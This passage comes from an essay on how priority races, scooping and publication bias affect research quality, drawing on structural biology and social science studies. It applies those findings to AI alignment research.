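The team then tried several remedies. One of them, giving more credit to scientists who came second, led to larger samples. Some journals have begun to do this through "scoop protection". Tiokhin told Biocompare, in *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, that such schemes help but are "not sufficient".

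Making each study take more work to start also helped. If every study requires a fixed amount of upfront work, such as registering a detailed plan, running many small studies becomes a bad way to earn credit. The same reasoning counts against some reforms that seem like clear improvements, such as faster journal decisions. It also gives some reason to worry about alignment, where a forum post takes an afternoon. But forum readers may criticise a weak post within hours, whereas scientists in the simulation lose nothing by publishing weak work.

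In the simulation, larger rewards for negative results encouraged scientists to run many small studies, the opposite of what reformers hope for. Scientists received the same reward for a publication however weak the study behind it. Small studies often miss real effects, so once negative results were well rewarded, scientists could do well by running many such studies and reporting that they had found nothing. Tiokhin concludes that rewarding negative results will backfire unless something else maintains research quality.

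One reviewer complained that both major results seemed "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". That is fair for the main result, because if larger samples take longer and slower scientists lose races, rewarding speed is bound to favour smaller samples. The result about negative findings is less obvious, and it gives researchers an assumption to check: whether readers give less credit to a weak study.

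Quality can also fall without a race. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an earlier simulation by Smaldino and McElreath in which rewarding scientists for the number of their publications was enough to lower quality and increase false discoveries. An alignment researcher who needs three papers to get a job could cut corners on all of them even if she isn't worried about being scooped. Some experimental evidence suggests that competition has a separate effect. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, by Tiokhin and Maxime Derex, reports that people who competed to be first in a laboratory game gathered less information.

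### Why dead ends stay private

Akcigit and Liu (2016) model two firms that both begin on a risky line of research, which will either yield a large prize or turn out to be a dead end. There is also a safe line with a smaller but certain prize. On each line, the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Successes are public, but neither firm can see which line the other is working on or whether the other has hit a dead end.

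Suppose one firm finds out that the risky line is a dead end. Announcing this would earn it nothing and would let the other firm start competing for the safe prize sooner. So the first firm switches to the safe line without telling anyone and has that line to itself for a while.

If the safe prize were worth no more than the cost of winning it, the firm would gain nothing by hiding the dead end. Any profit at all is enough to change that. In Akcigit and Liu's example, with numbers chosen to resemble the drug industry, a profit of one dollar on the safe prize makes both firms hide their dead ends. Their combined value then falls by $19.3 million, or 12 percent. (The example is so stark partly because announcing a dead end costs nothing. An alignment researcher has to spend time writing hers up, so she might stay quiet even if she had no rivals to mislead.)

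Most of this loss comes from firms working on a line that the other firm already knows is hopeless. A smaller part comes from giving up too early. A firm that hears nothing from its rival gets suspicious, because the rival may have hit a dead end and left. If the firm starts with a belief µ that the risky line is good, then after t months of silence its belief has fallen to

µ / (1 + (1 − µ)λt),

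where λ is the monthly rate at which the rival gets results. In the example, the weaker firm starts at 17 percent, and its rival's rate is 6.5 percent a month. After 36 months the weaker firm's belief is down to about 6 percent and it leaves, even though the line may be good and the rival may still be working on it.

A lack of published work is at least as hard to interpret in alignment. If nobody has published on a promising way to train honest models, several groups may have tried it and failed, or nobody may have tried it. A newcomer who knows few people in the field is least able to find out which.

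Hidden failures can also make researchers more careful. In *Negative Results in Science*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti model two players who each gather evidence about a risky project and compete to invest in it first. A player who hasn't invested yet may have privately received bad news, so when bad news is likely to be private, each player waits for more evidence. Secrecy about failures can therefore partly offset the pressure to rush, although the players wait because they lack information that their rival may already have.

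Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to report dead ends. Each firm tells a mediator as soon as it finds one, and the other firm pays it. When the profit on the safe prize is $10 million, payments of $4.7 million to the weaker firm and $1.8 million to the stronger one are enough to make both report immediately. The weaker firm needs more because, after reporting, it faces a stronger competitor on the safe line. If credit works the same way, a newcomer would need more of it than a famous laboratory would to make reporting a failure worthwhile.

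Tiokhin's warning about rewarding negative results seems to conflict with Akcigit and Liu's model because the two models differ in what other people can check. Akcigit and Liu assume that a firm can prove it has reached a dead end. In Tiokhin's simulation, a scientist gets the reward even if the study was too small to show anything. An alignment researcher who reports that a training method failed could be in either position. Readers can learn that the method is probably hopeless if she releases her code and shows that she tried the obvious variations, but they learn very little if she tried it for a week with one model. A proof that some goal is impossible is easier to reward, and Akcigit and Liu mention that some academic fields already publish impossibility results.

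An AI company may also hide a negative result for commercial reasons, even if the researcher wants to publish it. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models a firm that bargains with its scientists over how much they may disclose. The scientists want to publish, but disclosure can hurt the firm. Giving researchers more credit for negative results might make them bargain harder, but it wouldn't remove the company's reason to refuse.

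### Credit for partial progress

A researcher who has solved the first part of a problem can publish it now or withhold it to get a head start on the next part. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, ask how to divide the credit so that she publishes immediately. In their model, a project consists of steps, and nobody can start a step without the answers to the steps it depends on. Each step has its own reward, which goes to the first person to share the answer publicly.

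In the simplest case there are two equally able researchers and two steps, and the first step takes half as long as the second on average. If both researchers share at once, each expects half the total credit. Suppose one of them decides to hold back the first answer until she also has the second:

- Half the time she solves the first step before her rival. She then has a one in three chance of finishing the second step before the rival finishes the first, in which case she takes all the credit. Otherwise the rival catches up and claims the first step, and they race for the second on equal terms.
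- The other half of the time the rival solves the first step and shares it, and again they race for the second on equal terms.

If the first step earns R₁ in credit and the second earns R₂, a researcher expects (2R₁ + 7R₂)/12 from holding back and (R₁ + R₂)/2 from sharing. Holding back is better if the second step earns more than four times as much credit as the first. If the steps are worth 1 and 2, she expects 1.33 from holding back and 1.5 from sharing. If they are worth 1 and 6, she expects 3.67 from holding back and 3.5 from sharing.

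Banerjee and colleagues show that making the credit for each step proportional to its difficulty works much more generally. When the steps form a single chain, it's enough for each earlier step to earn a fraction of its proportional credit relative to any later one, where the fraction is the ablest researcher's share of total ability. With ten equal researchers and the same two steps, the first needs only a twentieth as much credit as the second. If one company had 90 percent of the total ability, the first step would need nearly half as much credit as the second, because a dominant company has less reason to worry that a rival will catch up.

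Withholding intermediate results can slow research greatly. Ten equal researchers who share every step finish a chain of steps in a tenth of the time that one would need alone. If all the credit goes to the last step, each of them works through the whole chain separately, and the time lost grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

Philosophers have debated how far self-interest alone leads scientists to share. Thomas Boyer (2014) and Remco Heesen (2017) describe models in which scientists who care only about credit often publish intermediate results, because each one earns credit and somebody else might publish it first. Strevens (2017) doubts that these incentives are enough and compares sharing to a social contract. Everyone is better off if everyone shares, but each scientist would do better still by withholding their own results.

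Proportional credit is easiest to apply when people can list the steps in advance and agree on how hard each one is. A project to build a large benchmark might meet these conditions, but Ines's work on deference doesn't. Its first step might be an example showing that the usual notion of deference makes no sense, and readers may find the example obvious once they see it, even if it took her a year to find. They would then give her too little credit, so she would have a reason to keep the example to herself until she had a theory to go with it. But few people are working on deference, so she might lose little by sharing early and could gain useful criticism.

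### Researchers who want the problem solved by anyone

Many people in alignment say that they mainly want the problem solved and don't mind who solves it. Hill and Stein show that someone who doesn't care who finishes first would stop working at the same point as a scientist with no rivals. In the illustration above, such a person would reach a quality of 0.80 even under winner-take-all.

A researcher with mixed motives stops at a quality somewhere in between. Suppose she cares equally about her own credit and about the world getting an answer from somebody, and expects a rival's paper to be as good as hers. Under winner-take-all, the threat of a rival counts half as much as it would if she cared only about credit, so she stops when Q′/Q is 0.25 + 0.375, at a quality of about 0.62.

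She might also have an unselfish reason to hurry, if she thinks that her rivals are careless and that whatever comes out first will settle what people believe. In the extreme case, she thinks a rival's paper would be worthless but would still settle the question, and she stops at 0.50, just as someone who wants only credit would. People who are sure that their own group is the careful one could therefore race as hard as people who want only credit.

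Someone who wants the problem solved would also tell others about dead ends and partial progress, if writing them up took less time than it saved. The Polymath Project, in which mathematicians work together on open problems on a public blog, suggests that some researchers will do this for little credit. Akcigit and Liu report that 27 mathematicians solved the first problem in 37 days, through more than 800 comments that included many mistakes and false starts. The group published the results under a shared pseudonym. But Banerjee and colleagues note that such projects have stayed small, and think they will need ways to credit individuals in order to grow. Alignment researchers may also have a reason for secrecy that these mathematicians lacked, since a result could help someone build a more dangerous system.

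Researchers who want the problem solved, no matter by whom, can still make a poor choice of what to work on. If they all pick the most promising approach, nobody may try the one that would have worked, as with Kitcher's chemists. To avoid this, each has to ask where one more researcher would help most.

Researchers may share more of their results if they have a stake in each other's success. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* applies an idea from evolutionary biology, that individuals who share a fate compete less and cooperate more. If a funder judged a group of alignment researchers by what they achieved together, a member who reported a dead end would benefit from the time it saved her colleagues. She might still hide it from other groups.

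In Tiokhin's simulation, carelessness spreads without any scientist choosing it, because careless scientists earn more and the next generation copies them. If alignment employers reward people who publish first, researchers who wait until their work is ready may leave the field, however much they care about it. An unselfish researcher who sees this coming has a reason to seek credit too. Ines could care only about making AI safe and still post her benchmark six weeks early, because without the credit she might lose the next grant and the work it would have funded.

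## Races measured in structural biology, and what computer scientists report

In the models, the damage from rushing depends on how much credit the losing team gets and how likely each team thinks it is to lose. Hill and Stein measured both in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Losing teams there keep much of the credit, but scientists expect to lose far more of it than they do. They also do worse work on the most important proteins. There is much less evidence for AI research. Some researchers have told interviewers that they fear being scooped, but the interviews don't show how often scooping happens or how much it harms them.

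### Finding the races

Races are hard to study because a team that sees its result in somebody else's paper may drop the project, leaving no trace of it in any list of publications. Even when both teams publish, someone has to judge whether their papers answer the same question. In Hill and Stein's example from economics, two papers on the minimum wage and employment can appear close together but use such different methods that neither scoops the other.

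Structural biology has a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, that largely solves both problems. Most journals require scientists to deposit a protein's structure there before publication. The archive records the deposit date but hides the structure, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure anyway. It also groups proteins by how closely their chains of amino acids match, so an outsider can tell when two teams have solved the same or a very similar protein.

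Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams had each deposited a structure of the same or a similar protein before either structure became public. The team whose structure came out second had therefore finished without seeing the winner's, and would probably have been first if the winner hadn't existed. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

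In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on a pair of linked proteins in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure in March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public that June and Leiden's in August. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39.

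Winners and losers were nearly alike in other respects, as a fair comparison requires. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from North America, Europe and the top 50 universities. Based on the teams' backgrounds and past work, Hill and Stein would have expected the winners to get about 6 percent more citations even without winning. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results, and winners and losers produced structures of about equal quality. Winners might still have been better in some way that the archive doesn't record, such as how well they wrote.

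### What the losing team loses

Losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations over five years than winning ones, which gives them the 44 percent share of combined citations mentioned earlier. They were also about 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. But 88 percent of winning teams published, and losing teams were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to do so.

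Editors and reviewers seem to cause most of the citation loss. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped paper received 16 percent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 percent once Hill and Stein accounted for the journal each paper appeared in. Of the scooped papers that got into *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review there when the rival's structure came out. This suggests that journals turn away papers that arrive late, though the evidence is indirect because journals don't publish lists of what they reject.

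If alignment readers behave like these biologists, they might cite two similar preprints almost equally, because they often see preprints before reviewers do. A conference reviewer could still reject the later paper for lack of novelty, which would hurt an author who needs an acceptance to get a job.

The size of the gap between the two releases also mattered. When both structures became public within a month of each other, the papers received about the same number of citations. When the loser came eight months later, it received about half as many as the winner. (Some of the slow losers may have been slow because their projects were weaker, so the delay itself may not account for the whole difference.)

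Hill and Stein also tracked citations to the scientists' later work for five years after each race, leaving out the papers from the race itself. Scientists on losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations. The loss was 34 percent for novices, who had been publishing for seven years or less, and 16 percent for veterans. Novices who lost were also 12 percent less likely to publish again in the life sciences, which presumably explains part of their citation loss, since those who stopped had no later papers to cite. Over ten years the effects were smaller and too imprecise to be sure of.

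Coming first didn't guarantee the larger share of the credit. Hill and Stein classed teams as better or lesser known by predicting their citations from their records and universities. Between evenly matched teams, the winner received about 55 percent of the pair's citations. The winner's share was 65 percent when a better-known team beat a lesser-known one, but only 46 percent when the lesser-known team won. The structures were of similar quality, so readers and editors probably used reputation to decide which paper deserved attention. In alignment, an unknown researcher who posts a result shortly before a famous laboratory might also get less than half of the credit.

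All of these teams had finished their structures before they were scooped. Another 1,778 projects were scooped earlier, after the team had collected its X-ray data but before it had deposited a structure, so these teams could still change their plans. They took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped after depositing, and more often put several structures into one paper. Their papers' titles were less likely to contain "structure" and more likely to contain words such as "function" or "mechanism". These teams were also more likely to build their models from an existing structure, which the winner's release now made possible.

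Some scientists who lost the race to a checkable answer turned to explaining what the answer meant. An alignment researcher who loses a race to publish a benchmark could do the same and study why models fail the test. Losing priority would then have moved the researcher away from a measurable problem. But the archive includes only the teams that carried on, so we don't know how many gave up before depositing anything.

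### What scientists expect to lose

In September 2019, Hill and Stein emailed a survey to 8,984 authors whose papers were linked to the archive, and 822 replied. Hill and Stein asked them to imagine having just completed a very promising project, and then to imagine that a rival had published the same thing in *Science*.

| | What scientists expected | All projects in the archive | Projects most like the imagined one |
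|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the imagined project was unusually good and lost the race early in the review process. The scientists were too pessimistic by that standard as well. But they may have been thinking of a wider range of rivals, because a paper on a different aspect of the same protein can spoil a project without counting as a race in the archive. Only 9 percent of those invited replied, and people who have lost a race may have been more eager to respond.

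In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill said that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they’re probably not". Lesser-known scientists expected slightly larger losses from being scooped than better-known ones did. They have some reason to, because readers tend to give better-known scientists more of the credit.

In the earlier illustration of when to stop, mistaken fears like these did far more damage than the real penalty would have. If alignment researchers overestimate the penalty in the same way, publishing accurate figures might slow them down without any change in who gets credit, but someone would have to collect those figures first.

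### Worse structures for more important proteins

*Race to the Bottom* uses the same archive to test whether scientists rush when they expect rivals. Hill and Stein needed to know how important a protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. They measured each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the first structure, based on facts available at the time, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in papers' citation ranks, though scientists choosing a project can't predict its impact very well either.

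For quality, they combined three scores that the archive calculates or checks itself, so that scientists can't inflate them:

- **Resolution**, the fineness of the detail in the X-ray data.
- **Fit**, how well the proposed structure predicts data that the scientist set aside while building it.
- **Implausible angles**, the share of the protein's backbone that bends in ways real proteins rarely do.

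These scores measure how well a team did the work, regardless of whether anyone cares about the protein. Hill and Stein remark that it's hard to imagine an equally objective ranking of papers in economics or mathematics. Alignment papers are also hard to rank objectively, because a benchmark score measures the AI system and gives little evidence of how carefully someone built the benchmark.

The main comparison covers 16,215 structures, each the first of its kind, from university and industry scientists. Hill and Stein compared high-potential proteins (the 90th percentile) with low-potential ones (the 10th). High-potential proteins were over 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years from data collection to deposit. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7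 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

Carelessness among the people who choose important proteins can't explain all of this. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same lead scientist, high-potential ones were still about 0.5 standard deviations worse, although the difference in time was no longer statistically clear. (The archive doesn't record how long a team spent growing its crystals, so the data on time are weaker than the data on quality in any case.)

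Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Larger structures tend to have lower quality, but allowing for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. To account for other kinds of difficulty, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which have much less reason to care about being first. Governments fund these groups to work through many proteins and deposit the results for others to use. The groups publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists.

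The publicly funded groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. The quality of the publicly funded groups' work still fell by about 0.26 standard deviations as potential rose, but among other scientists it fell by a further 0.4. Hill and Stein prefer this 0.4 as their estimate of the effect of competition and consider it conservative, since the publicly funded groups may also care a little about being first. The estimate assumes that the added difficulty of high-potential proteins is the same for both kinds of scientist. This is hard to check because the publicly funded groups mostly chose smaller and less studied proteins.

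Another result fits the story less well. Structures that were in an actual race took about five months less than others of similar size, but were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein reply that whether a race occurred is a poor guide to how much competition a scientist expected. Scientists may rush because they wrongly think they have a rival, or take their time because they don't know about one.

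They therefore compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins attract more competition because they matter for medicine, and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Their structures took about two months less work and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. Competition explains the lower quality only if nothing else made the human structures worse. And if actual races were simply a poor measure of expected competition, using them should have shrunk the effects on time and quality in about the same proportion, but the effect on quality almost vanished. Perhaps abler teams end up in more races, which would hide some of the damage. The comparison with the publicly funded groups is better evidence.

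### Repairing rushed work

Other scientists later solved many of these proteins again and recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. In the meantime, a rough structure may be enough to learn what a protein does, but designing a drug around the protein usually requires a more precise one.

The repairs are expensive because a scientist can rarely start from the earlier team's crystal. Hill and Stein multiplied the number of repeated structures by the likely cost of solving each one, and estimated a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The high estimate includes every repeat, even those that improved nothing. The low estimate still assumes that racing caused every improvement it includes, although scientists would surely have redone some structures anyway as their equipment got better. The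 calculation also leaves out the benefit of having a rough structure early. Hill told Kellogg Insight that society may in some ways be happy to pay for these repairs.

Some rushed work takes much less work to repair. Hill and Stein mention Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 bird species. If he had feared a rival and published a year earlier with half the species, somebody could have added the rest without repeating any of his work.

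The damage from rushing a benchmark depends on which step researchers rush. Ines tested four AI models instead of twelve, and anyone with access to the other eight could add them. If she had rushed the wording of her questions instead, somebody would have to rewrite them and test every model again. By then other researchers might have built on the faulty scores.

### Experiments in hurrying

The archive can't show what the same scientist would have done without a rival. Hill and Stein came closer with a survey experiment in which 309 structural biologists each read randomly chosen versions of a hypothetical situation. Those who expected to publish in a top journal put the chance of a rival team at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent among those who expected a middling journal.

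For a second question, some scientists were told that they almost certainly had a rival, and others that they almost certainly didn't. Those with a rival said they would submit the paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. They also said they would make 3.4 percent fewer checks across six kinds of check, and 5 to 10 percent fewer of the important ones, which were repeating the main experiment and running additional experiments.

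The scientists were randomly assigned a version to read, so harder projects can't explain these differences. But they were predicting their own behaviour, and few people like to admit they would skip a check. This may be why they said they would cut the time by a third but hardly reduce the checks. They might also have meant they would work longer hours, in which case a rival would speed up research with little loss of quality.

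Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in nine other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete responses in all. In every field, scientists said they would finish sooner if they had a rival, and in nearly all fields they said they would run fewer checks. Structural biologists, more than the others, expected important projects to attract rivals, so racing probably harms important work less in other fields than in structural biology. The survey didn't include any computing field, so it doesn't show where AI research falls in this range.

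An experimenter can watch people hurry in a laboratory instead of asking them about it. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, players gather data to work out a hidden fact. They can guess early, or gather more data and improve their chance of being right. Tiokhin and Derex rewarded some players for every correct guess. Other players faced a competitor who could scoop them, and these players gathered less data. The paper is a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the plan before the experiment took place and couldn't favour the paper for its result.

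The rules of the game created the competition, so the game gives clearer evidence of cause and effect than the protein data. It is a weaker guide to how much a working researcher would rush, because a player who guesses wrong only loses a reward, while a researcher who posts a careless result on the Alignment Forum may have to defend it to the people she hopes will hire her.

### What AI researchers say

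In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 15 researchers in AI and human-computer interaction why they post preprints. About half were students, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as working on alignment. One reason they gave was fear of being scooped. A PhD student said that if he waited for a conference to accept a paper, which might take a year or more, other researchers could publish his idea first. Another treated a preprint as a way of "putting a time stamp on the idea".

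They also gave other reasons. Thirteen of the 15 wanted more people to see their work, nine said that preprints were the norm, and seven complained about how long peer review takes. Thirteen also talked about the speed of the field, but the interviewers had asked everyone about fast-moving technology and the growing number of submissions. Fifteen people are too few to estimate how common each motive is among AI researchers generally.

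The student who feared waiting a year also described something close to the suspected effect on problem choice. He recalled that researchers could once spend a year on a good problem and define it properly, but said they now have to "look for some low-hanging fruit". He connected this with the pace of the field and with a fear of missing out, which social media makes worse. He also worried that within a few months a problem might stop being interesting or better methods might appear.

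A paper can go out of date like this even if nobody else publishes the same result, so the priority rule explains only part of his hurry. Easy problems also aren't necessarily measurable. A researcher could choose an easy one by writing a quick essay that proposes a new term.

A third PhD student remembered two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart. He thought that either team would have been scooped if it hadn't posted a preprint. Zhou and colleagues don't name the papers or report how readers divided the credit, and nothing indicates that they were about alignment. Even a large collection of such anecdotes would be misleading, because people remember close finishes in which both papers came out and seldom hear about a team that saw a rival's preprint and quietly gave up.

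To measure how alignment researchers split credit, somebody would have to find pairs of similar papers, establish when each team finished, and compare how the papers fared later. arXiv supplies dates only for posted work, and it has nothing like the hidden deposits that let Hill and Stein see projects that never became papers. The interviews can't fill this gap, because people can fear losing a race far more than the risk warrants, as the structural biologists did.

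### How alignment differs from protein research

Coming second probably loses researchers less credit in most alignment work than in structural biology. A protein has essentially one structure to find, but two benchmarks for whether AI agents hide their mistakes may use different tasks and catch different failures, so readers have reason to cite both. Theorems may be an exception. Hill and Stein suggest that the second team in an experimental field gets some credit for replicating the first team's result, which a second proof of the same theorem may not earn. The advantage of being first could therefore be larger for mathematical work on alignment than for much of the experimental work.

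Partial overlap also makes it harder to know who has lost a race. Two structural biologists can check whether they solved the same protein, but an alignment researcher who finds a preprint on her topic has to guess whether reviewers will consider her own paper new. This uncertainty may lead her to rush her next project, even if the reviewers would have been generous.

The two fields also differ in secrecy. Among the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed, 80 percent rarely or never circulated a paper before a journal published it, so for months after they finished a project, a rival could still publish first. An alignment researcher can post a paper within days of finishing it, so most of her risk of being scooped comes while she is still working. If two teams finish at about the same time, preprints should also keep the gap between their papers short, and structural biologists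 who published less than a month after a rival lost no citations.

But a preprint makes things worse for a team that hasn't quite finished. Dasgupta and David argued that the second team to publish gets little credit partly because it can't prove it would have succeeded without the first team's help. In structural biology, the dated, hidden deposit supplies this proof. An alignment team that posts three weeks after a rival can point to its private notes, but readers may not trust the notes or bother to look at them. A team that hasn't finished would therefore have good reason to post something rough as soon as it could. Ten of the 15 researchers Zhou and colleagues interviewed worried about the lack of quality control on preprints.

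Hill and Stein think competition would harm the most important work in another field only if researchers can tell in advance which projects are important and agree on them, are worse off if they lose a race, and can reliably improve their work by taking more time. Tests of newly released AI models seem to meet these conditions, because everybody can see that a major release matters and another month would allow more tasks and more careful wording. Conceptual work meets them poorly, because researchers disagree about which questions matter and can think for another month without getting anywhere. The evidence on rushing therefore applies best to the measurable part of alignment.

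The structural biology data provide much less evidence about how researchers choose between measurable and conceptual problems. Hill and Stein found that scientists favour proteins likely to bring them citations, but every protein in the archive is a measurable problem, so none of these scientists was choosing between a protein and a two-year attempt to work out which questions biologists should ask.

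Structural biologists once avoided races by custom. While the field was small, a scientist could announce that she had grown crystals of a protein, and everybody else would leave the structure to her. The custom collapsed as more people joined and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Parts of alignment are still small enough for colleagues to settle informally who works on what, but newcomers are arriving quickly, and people outside those circles can't respect claims they haven't heard about.

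## Results that are never published

The Protein Data Bank records finished structures even when no paper follows, but few fields have anything like it. Where someone has listed every study that researchers carried out, a large share of the disappointing results never became papers. In the best-documented case, most researchers gave up on these results before submitting them to a journal, and fear of coming second seems to have had little to do with it. Nobody can make the same count for alignment research, where AI companies also decide what their staff may release.

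### A complete list of experiments

TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments for social scientists on representative samples of American adults. An experiment might give different people different wordings of the same question. Peer reviewers reject more than three quarters of the proposals, and TESS requires samples large enough to detect a real effect. So if one of its experiments stays unpublished, a bad design or a tiny sample is unlikely to be the reason.

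Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, tried to find out what happened to the 249 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they had found none. They were able to classify 221 experiments. They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if it supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

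| Result | Never written up | Written up but not published | Published | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) | 82 |
| Strong | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) | 91 |

Authors were about 40 percentage points less likely to publish a null result than a strong one, and nearly all of that difference arose before submission. Once somebody had written a paper, the result made little difference. Ten of the 17 null papers reached print (59 percent), against 56 of the 87 strong ones (64 percent). If authors had written up null results as often as strong ones, and those papers had fared as well as the 17, the gap would have shrunk to about 5 points. That is probably too hopeful, because authors presumably wrote up the null results that they thought journals would like best. (The column for unpublished papers also covers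 more than rejections, since it includes anything that authors had drafted for a journal or conference.)

Twenty-six authors explained in detail why they had never written up a null result. Fifteen thought nobody would publish it, though some of them found it interesting. Nine had put it aside to work on other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

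Journals' preference for positive findings may therefore keep other results unpublished mainly because authors expect rejection and don't submit them. Earlier research in medicine suggests the same. Franco and colleagues cite several studies that followed clinical trials or conference abstracts and found little or no bias among editors. The best predictor of a result going unpublished was the author's own belief that it was uninteresting.

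Franco and colleagues don't report that any researcher mentioned a rival. Each team had designed its own experiment, so probably few worried that somebody else would publish the same one. Being first could still matter indirectly, because writing up a null result takes time away from a project that somebody else might finish first. The nine authors who moved on may have felt this pressure, or they may just have lost interest.

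### Papers accepted before the results exist

Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared published Registered Reports in psychology, which journals accept before the results exist, with 152 ordinary papers randomly chosen from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis". They looked at the first hypothesis explicitly tested in each paper. It was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports, according to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023).

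The 52-point difference may not come entirely from failures that psychologists hid, because ordinary papers could have reached 96 percent in other ways. Some psychologists may have tried several analyses until one worked, or thought of the hypothesis after seeing the data. Others may have tested claims they already knew to be safe, while researchers who doubted a claim chose a Registered Report. The comparison shows that ordinary papers greatly overstate how often hypotheses succeed, but we can't tell from it how many null results were never written up.

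Van den Akker and colleagues tested whether publicly registering a study plan, with no promise of publication, is enough to lower the share of positive results. They paired each of 193 psychology studies that had registered plans with a study on a similar topic that had none. The registered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower. The promise of publication may matter more than the plan. However, both groups contained only published studies, and psychologists who register a plan can still leave a null result unpublished.

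*Registered reports*, a smaller comparison, analyzed 60 parapsychology papers on extrasensory perception and moving objects by thought. In ordinary papers, 28.4 percent of the statistical tests gave significant results, compared with 8.4 percent in Registered Reports. If these powers don't exist, about 5 percent of tests should give significant results by chance, and 8.4 percent is statistically compatible with that. Most of the extra significant results in the ordinary papers probably came from selection of some kind.

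*Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that researchers published 98 percent of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48 percent of those with negative results. Scientific credit isn't needed to explain this gap, because drug companies sponsor many such trials and have an obvious reason to keep quiet about a drug that didn't work.

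### What researchers fear, and what happened to those who published

*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports on a 2024 survey of 11,069 researchers from all disciplines by the publisher Springer Nature. Nearly all respondents saw value in null results. Among those who had obtained one, 68 percent had shared it in some form but only 30 percent had submitted it to a journal.

The survey asked 1,489 people who had a null result, thought it was important to share, and still hadn't tried to share it about a list of possible concerns. Like the TESS authors, most (69 percent) expected journals to reject it. About half didn't know where to send it, 35 percent thought it would get fewer citations, and 13 percent feared for their careers. The list didn't include being scooped, so we don't know how many were concerned about that.

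People who did submit a null result were published more often than this suggests. Of 2,119 researchers, 58 percent said that a journal eventually accepted their latest attempt, which is close to the 10 in 17 from TESS, though probably by coincidence. Getting accepted can take a lot of work. A medical researcher in Denmark spent two years trying 11 more journals after the first rejection, and had to make the paper sound less negative. An American physicist's paper ended up in a fourth-choice journal, where colleagues missed it and went on treating the disproved idea as untested. Springer Nature didn't ask how many attempts a positive result usually takes, so we don't know how much harder null results are to publish.

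Of the 1,228 who had published a null result, 72 percent reported some benefit. The most common benefit was inspiring a new hypothesis or method (39 percent), and 28 percent said publishing had prevented unnecessary duplication. One in five reported some harm, but only 6 percent said it had hurt their careers. These people chose to publish, so they may have been the ones with the least to lose from it.

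The worst cases seem to be results that cast doubt on other researchers' claims. One physics professor showed that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases, lost a grant, and called the career effects "entirely negative", although others now cite the paper often. Ines was in much the same position when she found that another group's main effect depended on how she worded the instructions, except that she might also want a job from that group one day.

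### Why nobody can count the failures in alignment

Someone who read only the 106 published TESS papers would have counted ten null results, about 9 percent, and would not have known about the 38 null results that went unpublished. Readers of alignment research have the same problem. They can count the papers and posts that report a failure, but they can't tell from that count whether failures are rare and nearly all published, or common and mostly unpublished. Finding out would require a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew the results, and no such list is known to exist for alignment.

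The 65 percent figure from TESS can't be carried over to alignment research. An alignment researcher can post a failed method on LessWrong in an afternoon, which should make the share of unreported failures smaller. But TESS researchers had to win a grant before they could start, while an alignment researcher can try an idea and drop it within a day, which could make the share larger. It also isn't clear which of these attempts should count as projects. Funders and training programmes such as MATS presumably know which projects they supported and could follow them up as Franco and colleagues did, but this would leave out companies and anyone who changed topic halfway through.

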